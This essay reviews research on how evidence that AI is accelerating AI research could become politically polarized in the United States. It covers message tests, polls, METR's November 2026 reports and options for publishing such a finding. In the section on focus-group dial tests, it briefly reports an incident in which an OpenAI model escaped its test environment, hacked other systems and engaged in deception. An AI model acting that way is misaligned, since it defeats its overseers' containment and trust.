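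A claim that no party has taken up is also easy to make partisan. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, and a short message was enough to give other participants one. In October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, Trump's endorsement already divided Democrats from Republicans. Liberals and conservatives planted equal numbers of trees until researchers mentioned the climate. People without firm opinions can move in either direction, so acting early helps anyone who does it, including a politician who wants a partisan fight. Preventing a partisan divide is probably easier than repairing one, but a single good message at the beginning is unlikely to prevent it.

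### How AI is acquiring political sides

Legislators often divide over an issue before the public does. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan, each of which could easily apply to AI acceleration:

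- **Competing definitions of the problem.** One party might describe acceleration as a safety problem and the other as a race with China.
- **Preferred policy tools.** A rule that companies must report their progress is less divisive than a ban on training larger models.
- **Who takes part.** Legislators notice whether the witnesses at a hearing come from companies, unions or advocacy groups, and which party those groups usually support.
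- **Where the issue is placed.** A committee on consumer protection, labor or national security brings its own habits and alliances to a bill.

At first, legislators of both parties could work together on AI because neither party owned the issue and members deferred to nonpartisan experts. Sponsors could also move a proposal toward a less controversial policy area, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects already associated with one party, as lobbyists coordinated, and as debate moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

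This account fits the polls in which Democrats and Republicans agree about guardrails but split over a ban, though the evidence for it is limited. The survey covered a small fraction of the country's more than 7,000 state legislators, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. The case studies involved laws that passed, so they may understate how divisive the failed bills were. The legislators were also arguing about policy, and they could disagree about what to do about AI acceleration while still agreeing, at least for a time, on whether it is happening.

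The public may already be dividing over AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The researchers asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, then used a statistical method that sorts people by their patterns of answers. They found four groups, ranging from people who expect AI to assist workers and make products cheaper and better to people who expect companies to use it to replace workers and harm consumers.

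The optimists favored retraining and other policies to help workers adapt, while those who felt threatened favored regulations or bans to protect existing jobs. These views lined up with people's existing political preferences, and Borwein and colleagues think politicians could easily exploit them. A single survey can't show whether the divisions are growing, or whether party shaped people's expectations about AI or both came from something else, such as their work or their trust in business.

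None of the questions concerned AI speeding up AI research, but few people would consider that claim separately from its consequences. Someone who expects AI to take jobs would conclude that the losses will come sooner, and someone who expects cheaper products would conclude the same about the benefits. Both might accept the evidence and still disagree bitterly about whether the acceleration is good. If one party started using the claim to argue for a ban, though, people who like AI would have a reason to doubt that it is accelerating at all.

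## Tests of messages about AI risk

Researchers and advocacy groups have tested messages about AI mostly to find out what worries people or moves them to act. Few of the tests compared Democrats with Republicans. Organizations that want stricter AI rules ran several of the tests.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 come closest to showing how a message about AI might divide or unite people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a script. This script began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covered catastrophic risks, and ended with proposed regulations.

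The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Both liberals and conservatives then found catastrophic risks more plausible. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

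One likely reason is that an executive's warning also advertises the product, while the incident embarrassed the company. Conservatives weren't persuaded even though Musk had backed Trump in 2024, so shared identity doesn't seem to have helped much. But the script named all three men together, so the sessions can't show how conservatives would have reacted to Musk alone.

If the difference between the rounds is real, the executives' warnings would have widened the partisan gap and the incident would have kept it from widening. That is only a suggestion, for several reasons:

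- Engagious doesn't give the number of participants. If the groups were of the usual size, each round had a few dozen people.
- Nobody assigned people at random to one script or the other, so the August participants may simply have been easier to persuade.
- People in a focus group hear each other's reactions, and one horrified participant can influence the rest.
- The August script changed in other ways too. It admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber in favor of the argument that AI is dehumanizing.

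The summary also gives no scores for liberals and conservatives, so readers can't calculate the gap between them. It doesn't name a funder, but it calls the script "pro-safety", and the aim was evidently to find a story that builds support for regulation.

The July participants supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives responded better to specific measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents, than to "more regulation" in general, which fits the research on solution aversion. The results also suggest that people can support a modest rule without first accepting a frightening claim about AI.

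A finding of AI acceleration would be harder to present this way because acceleration is a change in a trend, while the incident was a single event. A model can escape its test environment whether or not AI research is speeding up, so opening a report on acceleration with that story might persuade readers for the wrong reason.

### Jobs, children and extinction

The Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations ran the best-known test of AI themes to learn how to mobilize the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports their survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The survey tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling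 message in each set.

Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about extinction last. The messages about children performed the most consistently, which suggests that their exact wording mattered less. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. Messages about weapons did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method ranks messages well, but it can't show how well any of them works, because the survey had no comparison group that saw no message. One message has to rank last even if all of them are persuasive. The survey also measured motivation rather than belief. A person can accept that AI is accelerating and do nothing about it, or sign a petition on chatbots and children without having any view on acceleration. A British trial with 3,467 participants in March 2026 similarly concluded that making people more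 aware of a harm is not the same as making them willing to act.

The researchers' explanation of why messages about extinction did poorly may be partly out of date. They argued that people avoid thinking about death, struggle with dangers they have never experienced, and consider an AI catastrophe unlikely. But most respondents to the 2026 Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, so it is hard to argue that the public won't take the subject seriously.

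The ranking could still hold. Trippenbach and colleagues note that about 60% of people were already worried about losing control of AI in 2025, when extinction ranked last, so a worry can evidently be widespread and still be a weak motive to act. Nobody appears to have repeated the ranking since the summer of 2026.

They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes warnings about self-improving AI feel unrealistic. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will be eight times as long after a year. Someone who assumes that every four months adds as many hours as the first four months did would expect it to be only four times as long. The survey didn't test this explanation, but it is worth testing because, to make sense of evidence of AI acceleration, people need to understand growth that is itself getting faster.

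Jobs may be a risky theme for anyone trying to keep a claim nonpartisan. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a technology policy think tank, accuses the firm Blue Rose Research of presenting a Democratic messaging exercise as neutral polling. According to ITIF, the last slide of the firm's report on AI and the cost of living shows that the purpose was to find which rhetoric about AI most "increases support for Democrats". Such research is legitimate, but if Democrats campaign on AI and lost jobs, a report that uses the same theme to explain acceleration could sound like part of the campaign, however well the theme scored in 2025.

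### Effects of news coverage on belief

A message that ranks last can still change what people believe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

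The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely than catastrophe. Advocates therefore don't seem to face the strict choice between the two subjects that critics of extinction warnings had feared.

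The main results combine people of all political views. But the researchers balanced their samples for ideology and published the data, so someone could check fairly easily whether the headlines affected liberals and conservatives differently.

Longer texts also change opinion. In an experiment published in 2025, about 3,000 Americans read a definition of AI, either alone or followed by a mock news article of around 400 words. One article described AI's benefits for health care, jobs, safety and education, and the other its risks in the same areas. On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and support for developing it by 0.67. The positive article raised them by 0.40 and 0.24. Only the negative article changed support for federal regulation, raising it by 0.21.

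The negative article also lowered people's faith in science to solve problems by 0.22 points. That could matter for a report on AI acceleration, whose readers would need to trust researchers while reading that research is producing something dangerous.

These estimates may be somewhat too high. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article. The control group ended up with 1,330 people and the two article groups with 829 and 877. If the groups were the same size at the start, more than a third of the people assigned an article dropped out of the analysis, and the remaining readers were probably more patient or more interested in AI. The researchers' university paid for the survey. The main results again don't include a comparison between the parties.

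An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used single sentences and found much smaller effects. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read about social progress, 55% among those who read that AI could bring many dangers, and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures of friendly assistants or menacing movie robots made no difference. The larger effects of the 400-word articles resemble the results for moral reframing, where a full article or exercise worked better than a few added words.

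The definition of AI can affect how people think about it. The FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026) describes framing research that included surveys of 8,255 American adults. In one test of definitions, 21% of participants said afterward that their understanding of AI had changed. The two most effective definitions made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to think of it as conscious. Such a definition might help a report on acceleration, since readers who hear that AI is "improving itself" could easily imagine a machine with a will of its own.

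For some people, though, new information may not matter much. *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (de Mello and colleagues) reports that a majority of Americans who oppose AI said their view would not change even if AI proved safe and beneficial. They may still be persuadable, since people are not always good at predicting what would change their minds. But their answers suggest that their opposition is partly moral, and that they might welcome or dismiss evidence of acceleration depending on how well it supports their existing view.

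### Who delivers the message

Only one of these experiments clearly separated the message from its source, and its messages were about energy use. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and a control group read nothing. Half of each message group read that the information came from scientific work, and half that it came from a news article. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council funded the study.

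People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows how far the average rating for each message was from the control group's average of 8.5.

| Source named in the text | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | +20.4 | −28.4 |
| News article | +20.7 | −30.4 |

The content of the text strongly affected people's answers. Its source made a detectable difference only to whether they wanted a refrigerator with AI.

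Messengers may still matter for AI. The news article was reporting research, so the two versions sounded much alike, and neither source belonged to a party. The experiment's listed measures also included no question about party, and two messengers with the same average effect can still change the partisan gap differently.

Scientists may well influence Democrats and Republicans differently. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that the two parties see similar risks in AI but differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. AI scientists may be less divisive than others. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that political ideology predicted Americans' views of AI scientists much less well than their views of climate scientists. It also reports that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists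 or scientists in general, largely because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences.

The Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly opposed blocking state AI laws, had almost 6,200 Americans rate quotations without telling them who the speakers were (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's call for AI developers to show moral discernment, and 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against working people. Fewer agreed with Altman's hopes for scientific progress (38%) or the investor Marc Andreessen's view that developing AI is a moral obligation (32%).

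These figures show which statements people like, but the statements differ so much that it is hard to say why. Few people will object to moral discernment, for example. If a second group had seen the same quotations with the names attached, the survey would also have measured how much naming each speaker raises or lowers support, and whether that effect depends on the respondent's party. Hawley's quotation would have been especially useful, since a Republican attacking a powerful industry is at least somewhat surprising.

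The same survey did randomize a party label. It described a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress who took one of three positions on AI, and asked each person whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans disagreed about blocking state AI laws. In the states Trump won most heavily, supporting the block hurt Republican candidates with voters from both sides, while Republicans in Democratic states tended to favor it.

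Children's safety appealed to both sides in this experiment, as Trippenbach and colleagues expected. But the experiment measured reactions to a policy, not whether people believe a factual claim when a politician from their party endorses it. Party labels did far more damage when Trump endorsed a COVID-19 vaccine.

### A public talk at Harvard

A speaker has much longer to make the case in person. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physics educator at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

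Attendees estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, so a shift of one range in the middle moves the median by 20 points. The average rose by only about 6 points. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

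Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. This fits the idea that messages work best on people who haven't heard them before, although two people are too few to show a trend among experts.

The audience was not much like the public, since it already put the risk at 50% and had chosen to spend an evening on a book with a frightening title. Only about half of the 180 attendees answered both surveys. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. The speaker is also a co-author of the paper. The survey had no question about party, so it can't show whether a conversation with counterarguments would persuade Democrats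 and Republicans equally. That is worth testing because the format gives people a fairer view of uncertain evidence than a slogan does.

### When conservatives were more wary

The political pattern looked different five years before these tests, when Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found that conservatives were less comfortable than liberals with AI that drives cars or diagnoses diseases. Conservatives also saw more risk in it, and the difference disappeared for harmless tasks such as recommending music. The link was weak, with social conservatism alone explaining 1% to 4% of the variation in comfort with AI in the initial study of 400 people.

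Castelo and Ward then used moral reframing to try to make conservatives more favorable to AI in health care. They gave each of 400 people one of two arguments. One appealed to purity by saying that AI would reduce the number of diseased people, and the other appealed to fairness by saying that it would give people more equal access to care. The table shows average support on the study's scale.

| Reader | Fairness argument | Purity argument |
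|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 7.90 | 7.07 |
| Conservatives | 6.51 | 6.76 |
| Gap | 1.39 | 0.31 |

The gap was more than a point smaller with the purity argument, but about three quarters of that difference came from liberals, who liked the purity argument less. Only about 54 conservatives took part, and the difference among them could easily have been due to chance. A follow-up with 200 conservatives added appeals to tradition and patriotism. Average support was 6.23 with the conservative argument and 6.26 with the liberal one.

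That follow-up failed fairly clearly, though it could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. Both experiments also compared one argument with another without a control group, so they can't show whether either argument worked.

Castelo and Ward argued that the original difference arose because conservatives are more sensitive to threats. If that were the main influence on opinion about AI, conservatives should have stayed more wary as AI grew more powerful. Instead, Anderson and Bishop found that the parties were about equally concerned by June 2025, and by late 2026 Democrats were clearly more likely to say that AI was developing too fast. The questions differed, and comfort with a driverless car is not the same as comfort with the pace of AI research. Still, the parties' positions and the president changed in those five years, while people's sensitivity to threats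 probably didn't reverse.

The old finding is therefore a poor guide to how conservatives will react to evidence of AI acceleration. It is more useful as evidence of how quickly the political meaning of AI can change, so a message designed around one year's partisan divide may be badly suited to the next year's.

### The missing experiment

The table shows how little of this evidence concerns the partisan gap in belief.

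| Test | Participants | Who ran or paid for it | Main outcome | Results by party or ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagious | Not given | Funder not named | Reactions to a script | Described, without scores |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Seismic Foundation, Blue State, Centre for Future Generations | Motivation to act | Ranking of themes only |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | University of Zurich researchers | Perceived risks and benefits | Not in the main results |
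| Experiment with 400-word articles | About 3,000 | The researchers' university | Expectations and policy support | Not in the main results |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 | Canadian research council | Beliefs about AI and the environment | No party question listed |
| Toscano and Stone | Almost 6,200 | Institute for Family Studies | Agreement, policy support, voting | Yes, on policies and voting |
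| Kestin and Soares | 89 | The speaker and the moderator | Estimated risk of extinction | None |
| Castelo and Ward | About 2,000 in five studies | Marketing researchers at two universities | Comfort with and support for AI | Yes, by ideology |

No experiment found so far shows people evidence of AI acceleration, randomly varies both the speaker and the message, and compares the effects on Democrats and Republicans. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a climate communicator reports finding no organization that trains trusted people, such as doctors and clergy, to talk to skeptical adults about AI risk.

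One registered trial does address identity. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, planned to have 600 to 800 people reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither, then answer questions about AI policy and divide $100 among four organizations. The registration had no results as of September 2026. The trial concerns how people respond to AI's consequences, not whether they accept evidence about its progress. With 600 people, it would be likely to detect a difference between identity groups' reactions only if the difference was at least 0.56 standard deviations, several times the usual effect of a climate message.

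By the same arithmetic, the missing experiment would need about 3,100 people if it compared two speakers and aimed for a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the parties' reactions. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 12,500 people, which is more than any AI test in the table had but well under half the size of the 2026 American megastudy on climate.

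## How an early finding of AI acceleration could be released

Nobody has run an experiment on how Democrats and Republicans react to evidence of AI acceleration, but organizations are already publishing such evidence. METR released two reports of it in November 2026. The later one, published on November 20, is a good test case because its headline number is easy to repeat and misunderstand.

### What METR measured

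*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizons of AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays specialists to attempt each task and times the ones who succeed. It then runs each model on the tasks several times, fits a curve that relates the human completion time to the model's chance of success, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a ten-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model works for ten hours.

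The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to 270, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising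 the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed that easier range by March 2025, so it doesn't explain their progress since then.

None of this shows that AI is speeding up AI research. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals is growing at a steady rate. Acceleration would shorten the intervals, and they seem to have shortened, from 6.6 months before October 2024 to 4.6 months afterward in the UN panel's charts, and now to 3.6. But more chips, better training or a change in the tasks could also have shortened them.

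The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Still, the best models have improved at this within a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because they depend on converting scores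 from a different index, but conversion error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

METR's other November report did address the cause. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the numbers. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The public part of the evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

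METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. This report has the more direct evidence of acceleration, but readers have to take much more of it on trust.

### How strongly to word the claim

A publisher can lead with one number, give a range, or describe the finding without a number. Vague words are risky. When people read that "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists agreed, they guessed that about 60% did. A range is more honest than a single number, but it may persuade slightly less, and people can quote whichever end suits them. If the estimated speedup is 1.3 to 3 times, one side can use the low end to report a modest improvement while the other uses the high end to report an explosion.

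Even a precise estimate can be spun. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the company's private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) got a much bigger number from the same finding. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) AI progress comes from computing power as well as better methods, so doubling overall progress through methods alone would require them to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of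 that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra settles on about 10 because ideas get harder to find as research advances. A journalist could therefore write "twice as fast" or "ten times as fast" about the same company in the same month, although the second figure depends on far more assumptions.

METR faced a similar choice in 2025, when it found that experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools. METR (2025) considered leading with the statistically stronger result, that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. It chose to lead with the slowdown, partly because playing it down would have favored METR's own view that AI is advancing quickly. It also put as many limitations as it could in the main chart's title, because many people had read its first time-horizon paper as a claim about all tasks, when it covered only software tasks that a computer can score. METR writes its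 own short summaries because it expects that people with less context will otherwise write them. Doing the same seems right for a finding of AI acceleration, and the main limitation should be in the same sentence as the number.

The wording should also distinguish the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the Anthropic findings as strong evidence for the first claim but only moderate evidence for the second. Shortages of computing power could still slow progress. Readers will probably take an unspecified claim of "acceleration" as a prediction of runaway progress.

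### Whether to define acceleration in advance

If people agree on a test before they see the result, it's harder for them to reject the result just because they dislike it. No experiment has shown that this prevents a partisan split. The closest evidence is METR's small forecasting pilot, in which experts and superforecasters gave almost the same odds of rapid progress once they assumed a specific research result.

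As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where automation is a plausible cause. The word "plausible" leaves room for disagreement about whether the threshold has been met. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed it, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

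Measurement error is another problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated one model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a publisher had promised to issue a warning when a model's time horizon reached 24 hours, this estimate could not have shown whether the model had reached that threshold.

A better rule might require that progress run at least 1.5 times as fast as before for a year, that the margin of error rule out an unchanged rate, and that most independent reviewers attribute at least half of the increase to AI. METR's main estimate for Anthropic would meet the first two conditions, but the third would depend on evidence that outsiders can't see. A publisher would also have to keep people from treating a result just below the threshold as a sign that there is nothing to worry about.

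### Whether to attach a policy

Solution aversion is a good reason to publish the finding without recommending a remedy, particularly a pause, since voters' support for a temporary ban on more powerful systems differed by 17 points between the parties. But others will soon propose remedies, and a publisher that recommends none lets the loudest commentator choose. Four days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), wrote that "we could stop the labs" and urged Congress to consider a subpoena.

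A publisher could call for disclosure, a policy that fits the finding unusually well because people don't have to believe in acceleration to want to know whether it's happening. Mowshowitz is alarmed about acceleration and Naam thinks the popular forecasts of it are badly wrong, but both want more of Anthropic's evidence released. Anthropic objects that the details could help rivals go faster. That may be true, so the publisher might have to ask instead for confidential inspection by people both parties trust. Some readers would still see any request as lobbying.

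### Who could vouch for it

The company that has the evidence, an outside evaluator, or a government body can vouch for the finding. Citing the CDC influenced Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts on masks, which favors an official source, but no American agency has a comparable record on AI acceleration. Whoever the messenger is, it matters whether they would have said the same thing regardless of the evidence.

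METR exists partly to give early warnings, so a critic would expect it to give one. Its 2025 study helps its credibility because it found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, and a group that only wanted to frighten people would not have published that result. This should matter most to people who think AI is overhyped.

**Skeptics** would be better still. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the models' weak results on them. If Kapoor or Naam announced that new data had changed their mind, they would be giving up a public position, and neither speaks for a party. A publisher can't arrange for this to happen, so it can only show skeptics the data early and print whatever they conclude.

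In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 **AI company employees** asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many presumably own shares that would lose value if development slowed, so the letter seems to be against their interest. That should make it credible to people who suspect the industry of greed, though less so to people who see AI workers as activists. The employees also asked for a policy rather than presenting evidence that outsiders could examine.

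Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to protect itself from competition. If Sacks is right, Amodei's warning serves Anthropic's interest and is weak evidence of danger.

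The charge is hard to dismiss, since big companies can afford compliance and small ones often can't. But we would expect an adviser to a president who opposes strict regulation to make it, so it isn't strong evidence. Actions that cost money are more convincing than essays. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Support for the September call from the heads of rival companies doesn't add much, because the same rules might protect them too. Executives' warnings didn't sway conservatives in the July focus groups anyway.

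**President Trump** would reach Republicans better than anyone else on this list. But on September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By October 4 he had announced an AI task force, according to the Washington Examiner, and in early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails". On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Supporters of almost any position on AI can quote him. Endorsing the finding might not go against his interests, because acceleration is also an argument for racing China. His endorsement would probably put Democrats off, as his vaccine endorsement did, and he could withdraw it within weeks.

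**The signers of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence** include people from the left and the right. The statement, organized by an advocacy group called the Future of Life Institute, calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed from the right, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed from the left. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. Bannon was already a critic of the technology industry, so he gave up little by signing. He and Beck can still show conservatives that people like them worry about superintelligence. But a prohibition is the kind of remedy that divides the parties most, and few of the political signers could judge a claim about research speed. They might be more useful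 if they said in advance which evaluator they would believe.

### How to answer an accusation of bias

METR drew criticism before the November reports. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has there. In the same month, Bass (2026) alleged on social media that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success through foundations that hold Anthropic stock. That allegation is unverified. METR publishes a list of its funders and states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. These disclosures address direct payments from AI companies, but not whether METR's funders own Anthropic stock.

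A publisher can ignore accusations of bias, rebut them, disclose its conflicts before anyone asks, or give critics a part in the work. Ignoring them is dangerous, since an accusation of partisan bias cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Rebuttals may come too late, and the correction that Bolsen and Druckman tested did little. Disclosure can also give critics material. Gyges's evidence included METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR also disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company, which a hostile writer could shorten to "METR evaluator offered job by Anthropic". But the offer would look worse if a journalist found it first.

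The most convincing approach is to reduce how much readers have to take on trust. Fithian and ErnestScribbler were able to test the time-horizon trend because METR shares its data. For confidential evidence, METR could choose a critic, agree with them on the analysis before either sees the results, and publish both conclusions. If they disagreed, the release would contain conflicting conclusions.

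### Two sample announcements

Both of these invented announcements describe the November 20 finding. The first is the kind an advocate might write:

> AI has begun to speed up its own development. The tasks it can do are doubling in length every 3.6 months. Within a year it could finish projects that take an expert nearly seven weeks. Congress must slow the AI companies down now.

The second is more careful:

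> On software tasks that a computer can score, the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. AI is still weaker at work that needs judgment. AI may be speeding up its own development, but more chips or better training could also explain this result. We take no money from AI companies, though they let us use their models for free.

The advocate's version is shorter and more memorable, but its first sentence goes beyond the evidence, and its second omits the 50% success rate and the restriction to software. It ends with a demand that Republicans are less likely to support, which gives them a reason to doubt the first three sentences. If progress slows next year, people will remember that the publisher was wrong.

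The careful version could fail too. A headline writer might reduce it to "No proof AI is improving itself", which would be accurate but leave readers too relaxed. The careful version would also probably persuade fewer people on average. Nobody's guess is useful evidence here, but existing research suggests that Democrats and Republicans would react to it more similarly, because it names no remedy and makes no claim that a critic can easily refute.

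### Quiet, coalition or open conflict

People who want governments to be ready for AI acceleration disagree about how much public attention to seek.

It's probably too late to keep the issue quiet and brief officials in private, as some would do. Company heads, a presidential adviser and the president have all taken public positions on AI risk. Secrecy also makes people suspicious, and Naam called Anthropic's redactions "irresponsible". If the evidence leaked, whoever leaked it would choose the framing. Those who favor quiet can point out that climate change became partisan as politicians took over the news coverage, and that state legislators found it easier to cooperate on AI while neither party was identified with it. An obscure technical measurement also gives politicians little to fight over.

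Others want a visible coalition of Democrats and Republicans. If voters see people from their own side accept the finding early, they can believe it without being taken for members of the other side. The superintelligence statement shows that such people exist. But a coalition attracts attention, including from politicians who would gain by breaking it, and a member who changes sides, as Newt Gingrich did on climate, can do more harm than someone who never joined. Members would also find it much easier to agree that AI is accelerating than to agree on what to do.

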